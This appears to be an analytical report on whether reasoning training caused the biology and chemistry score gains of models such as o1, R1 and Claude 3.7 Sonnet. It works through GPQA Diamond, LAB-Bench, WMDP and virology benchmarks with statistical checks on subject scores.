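# Biology and chemistry benchmark gains at the release of reasoning models, and what caused them

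## The benchmarks, the models and the possible causes of a score gain

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out the intermediate steps of a solution, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Well-known examples are o1-preview, o1 and o3 from OpenAI, R1 from DeepSeek, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, all released between September 2024 and April 2025. Developers train these models by rewarding them for reaching answers that a program can check, which are plentiful in mathematics and computer code. As expected, the models became much better at mathematics and code, but they also improved at biology and chemistry. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports scores of 77% for o1 and 51% for the earlier GPT-4o.

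The gain in science is puzzling because a number theory problem contains no facts about enzymes or solvents. Training on mathematics may teach a model a way of working that also helps in other subjects, an effect known as transfer. But the new models may also have been trained on more science text than their predecessors, on science questions, or on the test questions themselves, or they may have spent longer on each question. The cause matters because developers use three of the four tests described below to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If training on mathematics alone raises those scores, developers cannot keep them down just by leaving biology out of the later training.

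### How developers make a reasoning model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes how a network that starts with random settings processes trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), while training adjusts it to give a higher probability to whichever token actually came next. Every token counts equally, whether it comes from a chemistry textbook or a cooking forum. The method scales well because nobody has to label the text. A model learns most of its biology at this stage. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions.

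Mid-training is a late part of pretraining in which the developer switches to selected data, often rich in mathematics, code and science. Developers tend to describe it in a single line. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) mentions only "targeted mid-training to improve specific knowledge and capabilities". A developer can add chemistry data at this stage to improve a model's knowledge of chemistry, and outsiders will see only a higher chemistry score.

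Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Each example pairs a question with a good response, and training raises the probability of every token in that response, as in pretraining. People or a stronger model can write the responses. Training on a stronger model's responses is called distillation.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several attempts at a problem, without example solutions to imitate, and receives a reward for each attempt that passes an automatic check. The check compares the final answer with a known one for mathematics and runs the program against tests for code.

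In an invented example, a model has to find how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly, and the answer on file is 24. The model writes eight attempts. Two of them factor 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5, multiply 4 × 3 × 2 and end with 24. The other six list the divisors one by one, miss a few and end with 20 or 22. The checker reads only the last number, so the two correct attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, then compares each reward with the group average. The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these scores. The model will therefore factor first more often, even though nobody told it to.

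Wang and colleagues show that a single formula covers all of these stages. Each update takes the direction that would make a token more likely and multiplies it by a coefficient. In pretraining and SFT the coefficient is always 1. In RLVR it depends on the reward and can be negative, so the model also learns from its failures. Many versions also subtract a penalty, so that training maximizes the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

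The reward in the example indicates only whether an answer was right. Thousands of such rewards could plausibly change how a model works through a problem, but they probably couldn't teach it the function of a protein that never came up in the training problems. If mathematics training does raise biology scores, it presumably does so by helping the model use facts it already has.

OpenAI's account of o1 fits that reading, as the skills it describes are not specific to mathematics. The company wrote that, through reinforcement learning, the model learned to recognize and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one failed.

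Test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, also matters much more for reasoning models. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. The same model scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function picked the answer from 1,000 attempts.

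### The four benchmarks

The table sets out the tests that carry most of the evidence.

| Benchmark | Subject | Question format | Score from guessing | Human baseline | Text or images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology | 198 questions, one correct option out of four | 25% | PhD experts 65% to 81%, depending on the source; skilled non-experts 34% | Text |
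| LAB-Bench | Practical tasks in biology research | Multiple choice, in several separate tasks | Depends on the options in each task | ProtocolQA 79%, FigQA 77%, CloningScenarios 60% | Mostly text; images for figures and tables |
| WMDP | Knowledge related to weapons | One correct option out of four; 1,273 questions in biology and 408 in chemistry | 25% | Biology 61%, chemistry 43% | Text |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting of virology laboratory work | Usually: select every correct statement and no incorrect one | Well below 25% | Expert virologists 22% | Text, often with images |

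GPQA came out in November 2023. PhD-level experts wrote its questions to be "Google-proof", so that a capable outsider with a search engine would still struggle. Published human baselines for it differ. The *All evaluations* page of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, gives 65% for PhD experts and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. OpenAI uses an expert baseline of 70%, and for the o1 release it recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the questions in the Diamond subset. The benchmark directory labindex lists 65% for GPQA as a whole and 81.3% for Diamond alone. The Diamond figure probably overstates the experts' ability, since questions were chosen for that subset partly because experts had answered them correctly. Whether o1 beat human experts in 2024 therefore depends on which experts it is compared with.

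LAB-Bench, released by the research organization FutureHouse in July 2024, covers routine biology work: finding a result in the literature, reading a figure, working out why a protocol failed, handling DNA sequences, and planning a cloning experiment. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), who include some of LAB-Bench's makers, write that the original used multiple-choice answers to make grading easier, pasted DNA sequences into the question, and showed each figure alone instead of inside its paper. They also repeat an earlier caution about the human scores on the cloning task, CloningScenarios, which models have since surpassed. Developers rarely run the whole benchmark. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, for example, covers four tasks: FigQA on figures, ProtocolQA on faulty protocols, SeqQA on DNA and protein sequences, and CloningScenarios.

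A question's format can affect scores as much as its content does. OpenAI (2024) reports in the o1 system card that it converted 108 multiple-choice ProtocolQA questions to short-answer questions and gave them to 19 PhD scientists with laboratory experience. The median expert scored 42%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 57%, compared with a published human score of 79% on the multiple-choice version. The people and the set of questions were different, so the format may not account for the whole gap. But multiple-choice options let a test-taker eliminate wrong answers, so a model that has become better at elimination will gain on the multiple-choice version and perhaps not on the short-answer version.

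*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test that measures hazardous knowledge in a model and helps researchers evaluate methods for removing it. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive material before publication. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning ability to use its knowledge. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) find that many of the questions resemble those in a science quiz. WMDP is therefore a useful contrast to the other tests, because better reasoning should help least where a question asks only for a fact.

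The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, is the hardest of the four. Its questions are meant to have answers that a web search won't turn up. The 22% in the table is the average score of expert virologists who had internet access and answered only questions in their own sub-areas. The scoring partly explains the low figure. In the standard format, a question lists several statements, and the test-taker must mark all the correct ones and no others. With five statements, each equally likely to be true or false, blind guessing finds the right combination once in 2⁵, or 32, tries on average. An expert who judges four statements correctly but gets the fifth wrong receives no credit for the question.

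Developers have run different versions of the benchmark. Anthropic used the select-all format with images. OpenAI reported results on 350 SecureBio questions in which the model picks a single answer, and scored the consensus of 32 attempts. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers only the questions that need no image, yet compares the result with the 22% that experts scored on the select-all format. Ho and Berg note that models find both the single-answer and the open-ended format easier than select-all. A rise between models in one company's reports is therefore more informative than any comparison between companies.

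Human baselines call for some caution on all four tests. xAI notes that the published ones probably understate what specialists with experience of the exact topic could do. Anthropic collected its own expert scores on part of the virology test and found that people did well only within their own sub-field. A model that passes the baseline has therefore beaten a specialist working somewhat outside their own sub-field.

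### The releases

- **12 September 2024:** OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and on the same day published benchmark results for o1 itself, which was still in development.
- **5 December 2024:** OpenAI released o1. It had run the biological and chemical risk tests on a near-final version with the same base model.
- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek released R1 and made its weights (the numbers that define the trained network) free to download.
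- **24 February 2025:** Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answers either directly or after "extended thinking", its name for a long chain of thought.
- **16 April 2025:** OpenAI released o3.

The name o1 refers to more than one set of weights. The GPQA scores from September 2024 are for a model that the public could not use until December, and later training improved its formatting and how it handled instructions.

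### Six possible causes

At least six things could have raised a biology or chemistry score between one of these models and its predecessor.

1. RLVR on mathematics and code. This is the transfer explanation. The model practices breaking up problems and checking its work, and then does the same with a question about reaction yields.

2. RLVR on science questions. A program can check the letter of a multiple-choice chemistry answer as easily as it can check the number 24. Developers can go further and let another model do the marking: xAI lists model-based graders next to verifiable rewards in its account of Grok 4.1. Direct practice of this kind would involve no transfer from mathematics at all.

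3. New pretraining or mid-training data. OpenAI names scientific literature and "reasoning data" among the key components of o1's public pretraining data, and adds paywalled content and specialized archives obtained through partnerships. A model that has read more papers will know more answers, with or without a chain of thought.

4. Distillation. Worked solutions from a stronger model carry a method and also facts. A small model that imitates ten thousand biology solutions may improve at both, and a total score will not show which mattered more.

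5. Test-time compute. OpenAI tested o1 at its maximum setting unless it stated otherwise. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the LessWrong post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* points out, Anthropic also published a GPQA result for which the model wrote 256 responses and a scoring model picked the best. Part of any gain may be the price of a longer computation.

6. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close paraphrases of them in the training data. The opportunity differs from test to test. GPQA had been public for a year by November 2024, when Anthropic's collection of web data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended, and WMDP and LAB-Bench had been public for some months. The virology test was still unpublished when that model came out; developers shared it among themselves through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Dates like these show only that a leak was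 possible.

Comparing scores from before and after a release is not enough to separate these causes. Between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning and let the model write for much longer before it answered. The pretraining data may have changed as well, but OpenAI has not published the mixture for either model. At least four of the six causes could have contributed to the 27-point gain on GPQA Diamond, and any division of the gain among them would fit the two scores equally well.

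Even with full disclosure, a score gain can be hard to divide among its causes, because the causes can depend on each other. Suppose that extra chemistry data alone would add 5 points to a model's score, that RLVR alone would also add 5, and that the two together would add 20. The other 10 points come from the combination, because the model needs both the chemistry facts and the ability to carry through a long derivation. In such a case, no single share of the gain can be attributed to mathematics training. Researchers can test how the score changes when mathematics training is added to a particular base model or removed from it, but the result may differ from one base model to the next.

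Identifying the cause of a score gain requires a comparison in which only one thing changes, such as the same base model with and without RLVR, RLVR on mathematics with and without science questions, or the same finished model on old and new questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a comparison with the same weights, and therefore the same pretraining data and any contamination, because the user can switch extended thinking off or limit its length. The model has been through reinforcement learning whether thinking is on or off, so the difference in scores measures the gain from writing the long chain of thought. It does not show how much the training had already changed the answers the model gives without one.

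## GPQA scores at release, subject by subject

In an appendix to its September 2024 announcement of o1, OpenAI broke down three models' GPQA Diamond scores by subject. The table gives each model's pass@1, the average percentage of questions it answers correctly in a single attempt. The question counts and the last column come from the calculation below.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Gain from GPT-4o to o1 | Points added to the total |
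|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 19 | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| Physics | 86 | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 | 33.3 | 14.5 |
| All | 198 | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

GPT-4o started at about the same level in biology and physics, so room for improvement explains little of the difference between o1's gains in the two subjects. o1 eliminated about four-fifths of GPT-4o's errors in physics, two-fifths in chemistry and one-fifth in biology. Most of the overall improvement came with o1-preview, which scored 22.7 points higher than GPT-4o.

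OpenAI did not state how many questions belong to each subject, but the counts can be worked out from a second set of scores in the same appendix. These scores count only a model's most common answer among 64 attempts, so each question is either right or wrong. The three biology scores are 63.2%, 73.7% and 68.4%, which are 12, 14 and 13 out of 19. The chemistry scores likewise fit 93 questions, and the physics scores fit 86. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study of nine models, gives the same three counts.

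The total is an average of the subject scores, weighted by these question counts. For o1 it is (19 × 69.2 + 93 × 64.7 + 86 × 92.8) / 198 = 77.3, which matches the published figure, and the other two totals match as well. Each subject adds its own gain times its share of the questions to the total gain, so biology adds 7.6 × 19/198, or about 0.7 points. On average, o1 correctly answered 29 more physics questions than GPT-4o, 23 more chemistry questions and between one and two more biology questions.

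The total score on GPQA Diamond is therefore almost useless as a measure of biology. If o1 had been no better at biology than GPT-4o, its total would have been 76.6% instead of 77.3%. The score for biology and chemistry together rose from 43.8% to 65.5%, but nearly all of that gain came from chemistry.

### How precise the subject scores are

Each of the 19 biology questions is worth 5.3 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error is how far a score would typically move with a different draw. For a score p on n questions, each marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For o1's biology score of 69.2%, √(0.692 × 0.308 / 19) is about 0.106, or 10.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) runs from about 48% to 90%. The standard error is 5.0 points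 for o1's chemistry score and 2.8 for its physics score.

These errors apply to single scores, and the error of the difference between two models can be smaller than one calculated from them alone. If the 19 biology questions in Diamond happen to be unusually hard, GPT-4o and o1 will both lose points, and the gap between them will change little. Comparing the models on the same questions cancels this shared part of the error. In Miller's formula, the standard error of the difference is √(a² + b² − 2rab), where a and b are the two models' own standard errors and r is the correlation between their results on individual questions.

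For biology, the errors of the two models' scores, a and b, are 10.6 and 11.2 points. If the models had answered two unrelated sets of questions, the correlation r would be 0 and the error of the difference would be 15.4 points. If r is 0.5, the error of the difference is 10.9 points. OpenAI published only averages, so outsiders cannot calculate the real correlation, but 0.5 is a reasonable guess. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the error of a difference is about as large as the error of one model's score, as it would be with a correlation of 0.5.

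By that rule of thumb, the gain in chemistry is nearly five times its standard error, and the gain in physics is more than six times. The 7.6-point gain in biology is less than one standard error. OpenAI's table is strong evidence that o1 was better than GPT-4o at chemistry and physics, but it does not establish whether o1 was better at biology. Confirming a 7.6-point gain would take about 150 biology questions, with one attempt at each.

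The true error is probably somewhat smaller than 10.9 points. A pass@1 of 69.2% on 19 questions means 13.15 correct answers, which is impossible in a single run, so OpenAI must have averaged over several attempts. Averaging removes the noise from a model answering the same question differently each time. Wang found that this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and that removing it can halve the error of a comparison. Even if the error were halved to about 5.5 points, a gain of 7.6 points would still be well within what chance could produce.

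In biology, the ranking of the two reasoning models depends on the scoring rule. On pass@1, o1 scores 3.3 points higher than o1-preview. But when the most common of 64 answers counts, o1-preview gets 14 questions right and o1 gets 13.

### What repeated attempts add

The majority-vote scores also give a first idea of how much extra computation at answer time can help without new training. GPT-4o scored 50.6% with one attempt and 56.1% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used, which closes about a fifth of the gap to o1's single-attempt score. Most of the improvement came in physics, where GPT-4o gained 9.1 points, compared with 2.8 in chemistry and 1.6 in biology. Majority voting is only one way to use more computation, and 64 short answers are not equivalent to one long chain of thought. Still, the result makes it unlikely that o1's advantage came from a larger number of ordinary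 attempts.

The majority-vote total of 78.3% for o1-preview in this part of OpenAI's appendix appears to be a misprint. The appendix lists 78.0% for o1, but the subject scores imply 147 correct answers out of 198 (74.2%) for o1-preview and 155 (78.3%) for o1. The 78.3% probably belongs in o1's column. The printed totals suggest that o1-preview was as good as o1, which the subject scores contradict.

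Balachandran and colleagues also counted a question as solved if any of five attempts was correct (pass@5). On this measure, GPT-4o came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average for a single attempt. They infer that simpler training methods, which teach a model to pick out its own best attempt, could have produced the same improvement. The inference is weak because each question has four options, so five random guesses would include the correct answer on about 76% of questions (1 − 0.75⁵). A model can therefore have a high pass@5 even if it often cannot reliably identify which of its answers is right.

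### The comparison with OpenAI's experts

OpenAI announced o1 as the first model to surpass experts with PhDs on GPQA Diamond. The experts it recruited for the comparison scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. o1 scored about 7 points higher than the experts, and o1-preview scored 3 or 4 points higher. o1's overall score has a standard error of 3 points, and the experts' score is also uncertain, so only o1's lead is fairly clear.

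o1's lead over the experts comes from physics. It scored about 5 points below the experts' overall average in chemistry and roughly matched that average in biology. OpenAI did not publish the experts' scores by subject, and chemists may well find the chemistry questions harder than physicists find theirs. The results therefore don't establish that o1 had overtaken PhD-level chemists or biologists in their own subjects, even on multiple-choice questions.

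### Independent runs of the test

All of these scores come from the company that sells the models, which could inflate them by, for example, presenting a majority vote as a single attempt. Epoch AI checked for such inflation by running GPQA Diamond on eight models from eight developers and comparing its results with the published scores, seven of which came from the developers themselves. Those seven were about 1 point higher than Epoch AI's on average. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, while Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest excess was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

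The comparison rules out large exaggerations, but it could miss one of a few points. Epoch AI's standard errors of 2 to 3 points include variation from the choice of questions, which could not have caused a difference between its scores and the developers' because both used the same 198 questions. Including that variation made the test less sensitive, so a developer's score had to be about 4 to 6 points too high to be flagged.

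Epoch AI picked the best model from each developer, so its eight models did not include o1. Balachandran and colleagues tested the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024. Averaged over five runs, it scored between 76% and 78%, as did Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI's 77.3% for the September version falls in the same range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about three times as many tokens as o3-mini and about six times as many as o1 to reach this level, so a longer chain of thought does not by itself explain why one model scores higher than another.

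### Other models and larger samples of biology

Other reasoning models besides o1 also score higher in physics than in biology and chemistry. Balachandran and colleagues found that all five reasoning models they tested scored more than 25 points higher in physics than in the other two subjects. The models wrote more on chemistry problems than on physics problems and still got fewer of them right. Measuring the gain in physics requires a comparison with an earlier model, because GPT-4o already scored 19 points higher in physics than in chemistry.

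OpenAI does not appear to have published o3's GPQA scores by subject. Subject scores for later models could not settle the question about biology on Diamond, because the best of them miss too few questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or only about seven wrong answers across all three subjects.

A better measurement needs more biology questions. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a benchmark from the research group M-A-P and ByteDance, has 26,529 graduate-level questions, including 1,120 in biology. Each question has nearly ten options on average, so guessing scores about 10%. The clearest comparison is between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the same company's ordinary chat model. The scores are in percent.

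| Subject | Questions | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gain | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,120 | 44.46 | 58.21 | 13.75 | 58.75 |
| Chemistry | 1,769 | 39.23 | 51.78 | 12.55 | 50.37 |
| Physics | 2,845 | 42.99 | 58.45 | 15.46 | 55.99 |

With this many questions, the standard error of the biology gain is only about 1.5 points, so R1 was clearly better at biology than V3. Its gain in biology was about as large as in the other two subjects. R1 beat V3 in all nine branches of biology in the benchmark, by between 4 points (biophysics) and 19 (botany), although the figures for single branches are much less precise.

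This differs from what OpenAI's table suggests but does not contradict it. With an error of up to 10.9 points, a measured gain of 7.6 on Diamond is compatible with a true gain of 14. The small improvement in biology at o1's release may have been bad luck on 19 questions, or it may reflect a real difference between the two tests or between the two companies' models.

*SuperGPQA* allows a rougher comparison of OpenAI's models by broad discipline. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 38.4% in science and 50.5% in medicine, while the December version of o1 scored 61.8% and 62.3%. The 23-point gain in science is unsurprising because the category includes mathematics and physics. The 12-point gain in medicine, on 2,755 questions, is better evidence than the GPQA Diamond results that o1 also improved in the life sciences.

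Two features of *SuperGPQA* could distort these comparisons. It used answers from several models, including R1 and GPT-4o but not V3 or o1, to find doubtful questions and to remove easy ones. Removing questions that were easy for R1 would, if anything, make R1's gain look smaller. *SuperGPQA* also allowed reasoning models 32,000 tokens per answer and all other models 4,000, which may have cut off some of V3's longer calculations.

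*SciHorizon* (2025), another benchmark with separate scores by subject, suggests the opposite for biology. R1 beat V3 by 9 points in chemistry and 12 in physics, but by only half a point in the life sciences. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turning on extended thinking added 4 points in the life sciences, 3 in chemistry and 6 in physics.

*SciHorizon* deserves less weight, because its scores seem to depend only weakly on reasoning ability. R1 leads V3 by 2 points in its mathematics section, compared with 21 points in *SuperGPQA*, and its overall ranking puts Mistral Small, a non-reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, ahead of o3-mini. Still, its results are a reason not to treat a 14-point gain in biology as typical.

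### What OpenAI has not disclosed

More precise scores would show how much o1 improved in each subject, but not why. OpenAI has not disclosed the mixture of its pretraining data, which problems it used in reinforcement learning, or whether o1 and GPT-4o were built on the same base model. It was no more open about its later models o3 and o4-mini. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives it 0 for disclosing how it acquired their training data.

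The missing information about the base model matters because non-reasoning models were improving too. OpenAI reports a GPQA score of 39% for GPT-4, nearly 12 points below GPT-4o. Scores also differ between versions of GPT-4o. On *SuperGPQA*, the May 2024 version scored 39.8% and the November version 44.4%. OpenAI does not specify in its table which version it used. If o1 started from a newer and better base model than GPT-4o, some of the 26.7-point gain would have appeared without reinforcement learning.

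OpenAI's tests of factual recall are weak evidence that o1 knew more than GPT-4o, or could at least retrieve more. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, GPT-4o answered 38% correctly, o1-preview 42% and o1 47%. The rise could come from new training data, or from the chain of thought if it helps a model recall a fact or reject a wrong guess. The smaller models offer some evidence against the chain of thought explanation, since o1-mini scored 7% and its non-reasoning counterpart, GPT-4o mini, scored 9%. However, a small model may have few further facts to recall.

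## LAB-Bench, WMDP and virology scores in developers' safety reports

The 19 biology questions in GPQA Diamond are too few to establish whether o1 was better at biology than GPT-4o. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports a larger test in virology, where o1 scored 59% on 350 questions from SecureBio, 18 points more than GPT-4o. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, the standard error of that gain is about 2.6 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

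Developers publish these scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. The cards contain very little about chemistry, so the evidence below is almost entirely about biology, even though o1's gain on GPQA was much larger in chemistry. OpenAI ran the chemistry part of WMDP on several models in early 2025 but left the results out, and Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

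### Virology: a large gain at OpenAI, none at Anthropic

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large chat model that answers without a long chain of thought. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* gives it 56% on the same virology questions. GPT-4o had scored 41% and o1 59%, so a non-reasoning model closed 15 points of the 18-point gap.

The table compares GPT-4.5 with three reasoning models. One of them is deep research, a web-browsing system that runs on an early version of o3. Its scores come from OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*. Where OpenAI tested a model both before and after its final safety training, the table gives the score after that training. All scores are percentages.

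| Test | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini | Deep research, with browsing | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, 350 questions, one answer to pick | 56 | 59 | 53 | 55 | 40 |
| WMDP biology, 1,520 questions | 85 | 86 | 86 | 90 | 61 |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions, written answers | 18 | 24 | 23 | 28 | 42 |

Reasoning training may have added much more than 3 points to o1's virology score. If OpenAI built o1 on a base model much like GPT-4o's, reinforcement learning and longer answers could account for most of the 18-point gain. But GPT-4.5 reached nearly the same level, presumably through more pretraining, so a gain of this size requires neither a long chain of thought nor the kind of training that produces one. An 18-point rise between two releases is therefore weak evidence that reasoning training caused it, unless the base model is known to be the same.

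Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed no clear gain in virology. Anthropic reports that its performance was "comparable" to that of its non-reasoning predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), and that both beat the human baseline. Anthropic used extended thinking in all its evaluations, which should have favored the newer model if thinking helped much. It also used best-of-N sampling, which means drawing several answers and keeping the best. "Comparable" could cover a gain of a few points, but hardly one of 18 points.

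Anthropic used the stricter select-all format, but that probably didn't hide an improvement. Suppose a question has five statements and a model's accuracy on each rises from 80% to 85%. If its errors are independent, the share of questions it gets completely right rises from 33% (0.8⁵) to 44% (0.85⁵), so the format would enlarge the gain.

Anthropic saw the same pattern on 33 sensitive, open-ended biology questions, with answers graded by outside experts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than human experts on 17 of them, a result similar to its predecessor's. The graders noticed that the thinking mode often did not seem to improve the answer.

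Other releases do not allow the same comparison. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers virology and LAB-Bench again, but their predecessor could already reason at length before answering. xAI reports 60% for Grok 4 through its API and 71% for the version on its website, but gives no score for a non-reasoning model. OpenAI (2025) states in its text only that o3 scored above the human average of 40%, which GPT-4o had already done.

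### Images as a rival explanation

Most questions in the virology test come with an image, so a model with better vision could score higher without knowing more virology or reasoning better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a more recent language model, counts 172 of 279 questions as needing an image. SecureBio's full version has 322 questions, so the numbers vary somewhat with the version.

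Human experts did about as well on the text-only questions (21.1%) as on the whole test (22.1%), so xAI's comparison of text-only scores with the whole-test expert baseline is fairer than it looks.

Models do seem to lose points on the images, however. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at least ten times on the full test, with content filters off. It scored 52.0%, the highest result SecureBio had measured. The year before, Grok 4 had scored 60% or more on the text-only questions. Grok 4 is unlikely to be better at virology than GPT-5.5, and the images are the obvious difference between the two tests. But xAI does not specify which answer format it used, and an easier format could explain part of the gap.

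Better vision is unlikely to be the main reason for o1's gain over GPT-4o, since both models can read images. The stronger evidence is that o3-mini, which accepts only text, scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI does not explain how it handled the image questions for o3-mini. If it left the images out, o3-mini's score suggests that a model can answer many of these questions from the text and answer options alone.

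### LAB-Bench, task by task

Developers choose different parts of LAB-Bench. Anthropic ran four tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, xAI ran three on Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, and OpenAI ran only its own written-answer version of ProtocolQA. None of them reports the literature tasks, where scores depend heavily on whether the model can open the right paper.

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Effect of longer thinking on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking |
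|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (faulty protocols) | Slightly higher | Higher score | 76% | 79% |
| FigQA (figures) | Slightly higher | No improvement | 29% | 34% |
| SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences) | Slightly higher | No improvement | Not reported | Not reported |
| CloningScenarios (cloning plans) | Slightly higher | No improvement | 45% | 46% |

Scores on all four tasks rose a little between the two Claude models, but a larger thinking budget improved only ProtocolQA. This is surprising because sequence and cloning problems resemble computation. The model has to find a site in a string of letters, cut the string there and keep track of the pieces. If practice on mathematics and code transfers anywhere in biology, it should transfer to these problems.

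One possible reason is that language models process text in tokens instead of single letters, which makes exact work on a long DNA string unreliable however long the model reasons. A short program can do such work reliably, but Anthropic gave the model no search or bioinformatics tools for this test. Finding the fault in a protocol doesn't require exact copying, and a longer chain of thought gives the model more room to check, one step at a time, whether each step would produce the reported result.

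Longer thinking did not raise scores on the other three tasks, so the small gains over Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) probably came from something else, such as newer pretraining data or other changes in training. Reinforcement learning could still have contributed by improving the model's shorter answers.

Model scores can be much lower on FigQA, which depends on vision more than the other LAB-Bench tasks do. xAI reports that Grok 4.1 Thinking matched the human score of 79% on ProtocolQA but scored less than half the human 77% on FigQA. It was also 14 points below people on CloningScenarios. A single average over LAB-Bench would hide these differences. By then, Anthropic had stopped using its four LAB-Bench tasks to rule out dangerous capabilities because it considered them saturated.

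Scores also depend on the answer format. On OpenAI's written-answer version of ProtocolQA, o1 scored 24%, below the median expert's 42%. Laurent and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 26 to 46 points on their successor to LAB-Bench, which asks for open answers in more realistic settings.

GPT-4.5 scored 18% on the written-answer questions, 6 points lower than o1. With only 108 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so o1's lead could be due to chance. OpenAI's confidence intervals don't rule this out, because they measure how much a model's answers vary between attempts at the same questions, and OpenAI warns that they can be too narrow for small tests.

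Results on BioLP-Bench also support the idea that reasoning models have a real advantage on written answers. In its 800 questions, a model must find and correct a mistake in a laboratory protocol. GPT-4.5 scored 29%, while o3-mini reached the expert baseline of 38.4%. The questions come from only 11 protocols, so they provide less information than 800 unrelated questions would.

The models' scores differ less on multiple-choice tests than on written answers. GPT-4.5 came within 3 points of o1 on virology. It also tied with deep research, at 72%, on an unpublished OpenAI test of practical laboratory knowledge that ordinary literature searches do not turn up. If reasoning models were mainly better at eliminating wrong options, their lead should have been larger on multiple-choice tests. It was smaller, though over only a few tests.

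By April 2025, one version of o3 had done at least as well as the median expert on OpenAI's written-answer questions. This version could browse the web, and OpenAI had trained it to answer even unsafe requests. All the other versions of o3 and o4-mini stayed below the median. Since then, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has found that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, protocol writing and laboratory troubleshooting. The institute is independent of the developers, so its finding makes it less likely that the rise is only due to favorable reporting.

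### WMDP: high scores before reasoning models

Reasoning models gained little on WMDP because chat models already scored high. OpenAI found that its chat model GPT-4.5 scored about as well as all its earlier models on the biology questions. GPT-4.5 scored 85% and o1 scored 86%, a difference of only about one standard error. Grok 4 scored 87% or 88%, depending on the version. Large chat models had evidently learned most of what WMDP covers during pretraining.

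OpenAI used 1,520 biology questions, more than the 1,273 in the published set, probably because its set comes from an earlier version of the test. A difference of a point or two between OpenAI's scores and anyone else's therefore means little.

The ceiling is at most part of the explanation, because o1 had not reached it. Deep research scored 87% on WMDP without browsing and 90% with it, which suggests that some of the remaining errors were gaps in knowledge that more reasoning would not fill. But OpenAI notes that WMDP is public, so the model may have found discussions of the test online. OpenAI classes the benchmark as contaminated for the same reason, and its card for o3 no longer lists WMDP.

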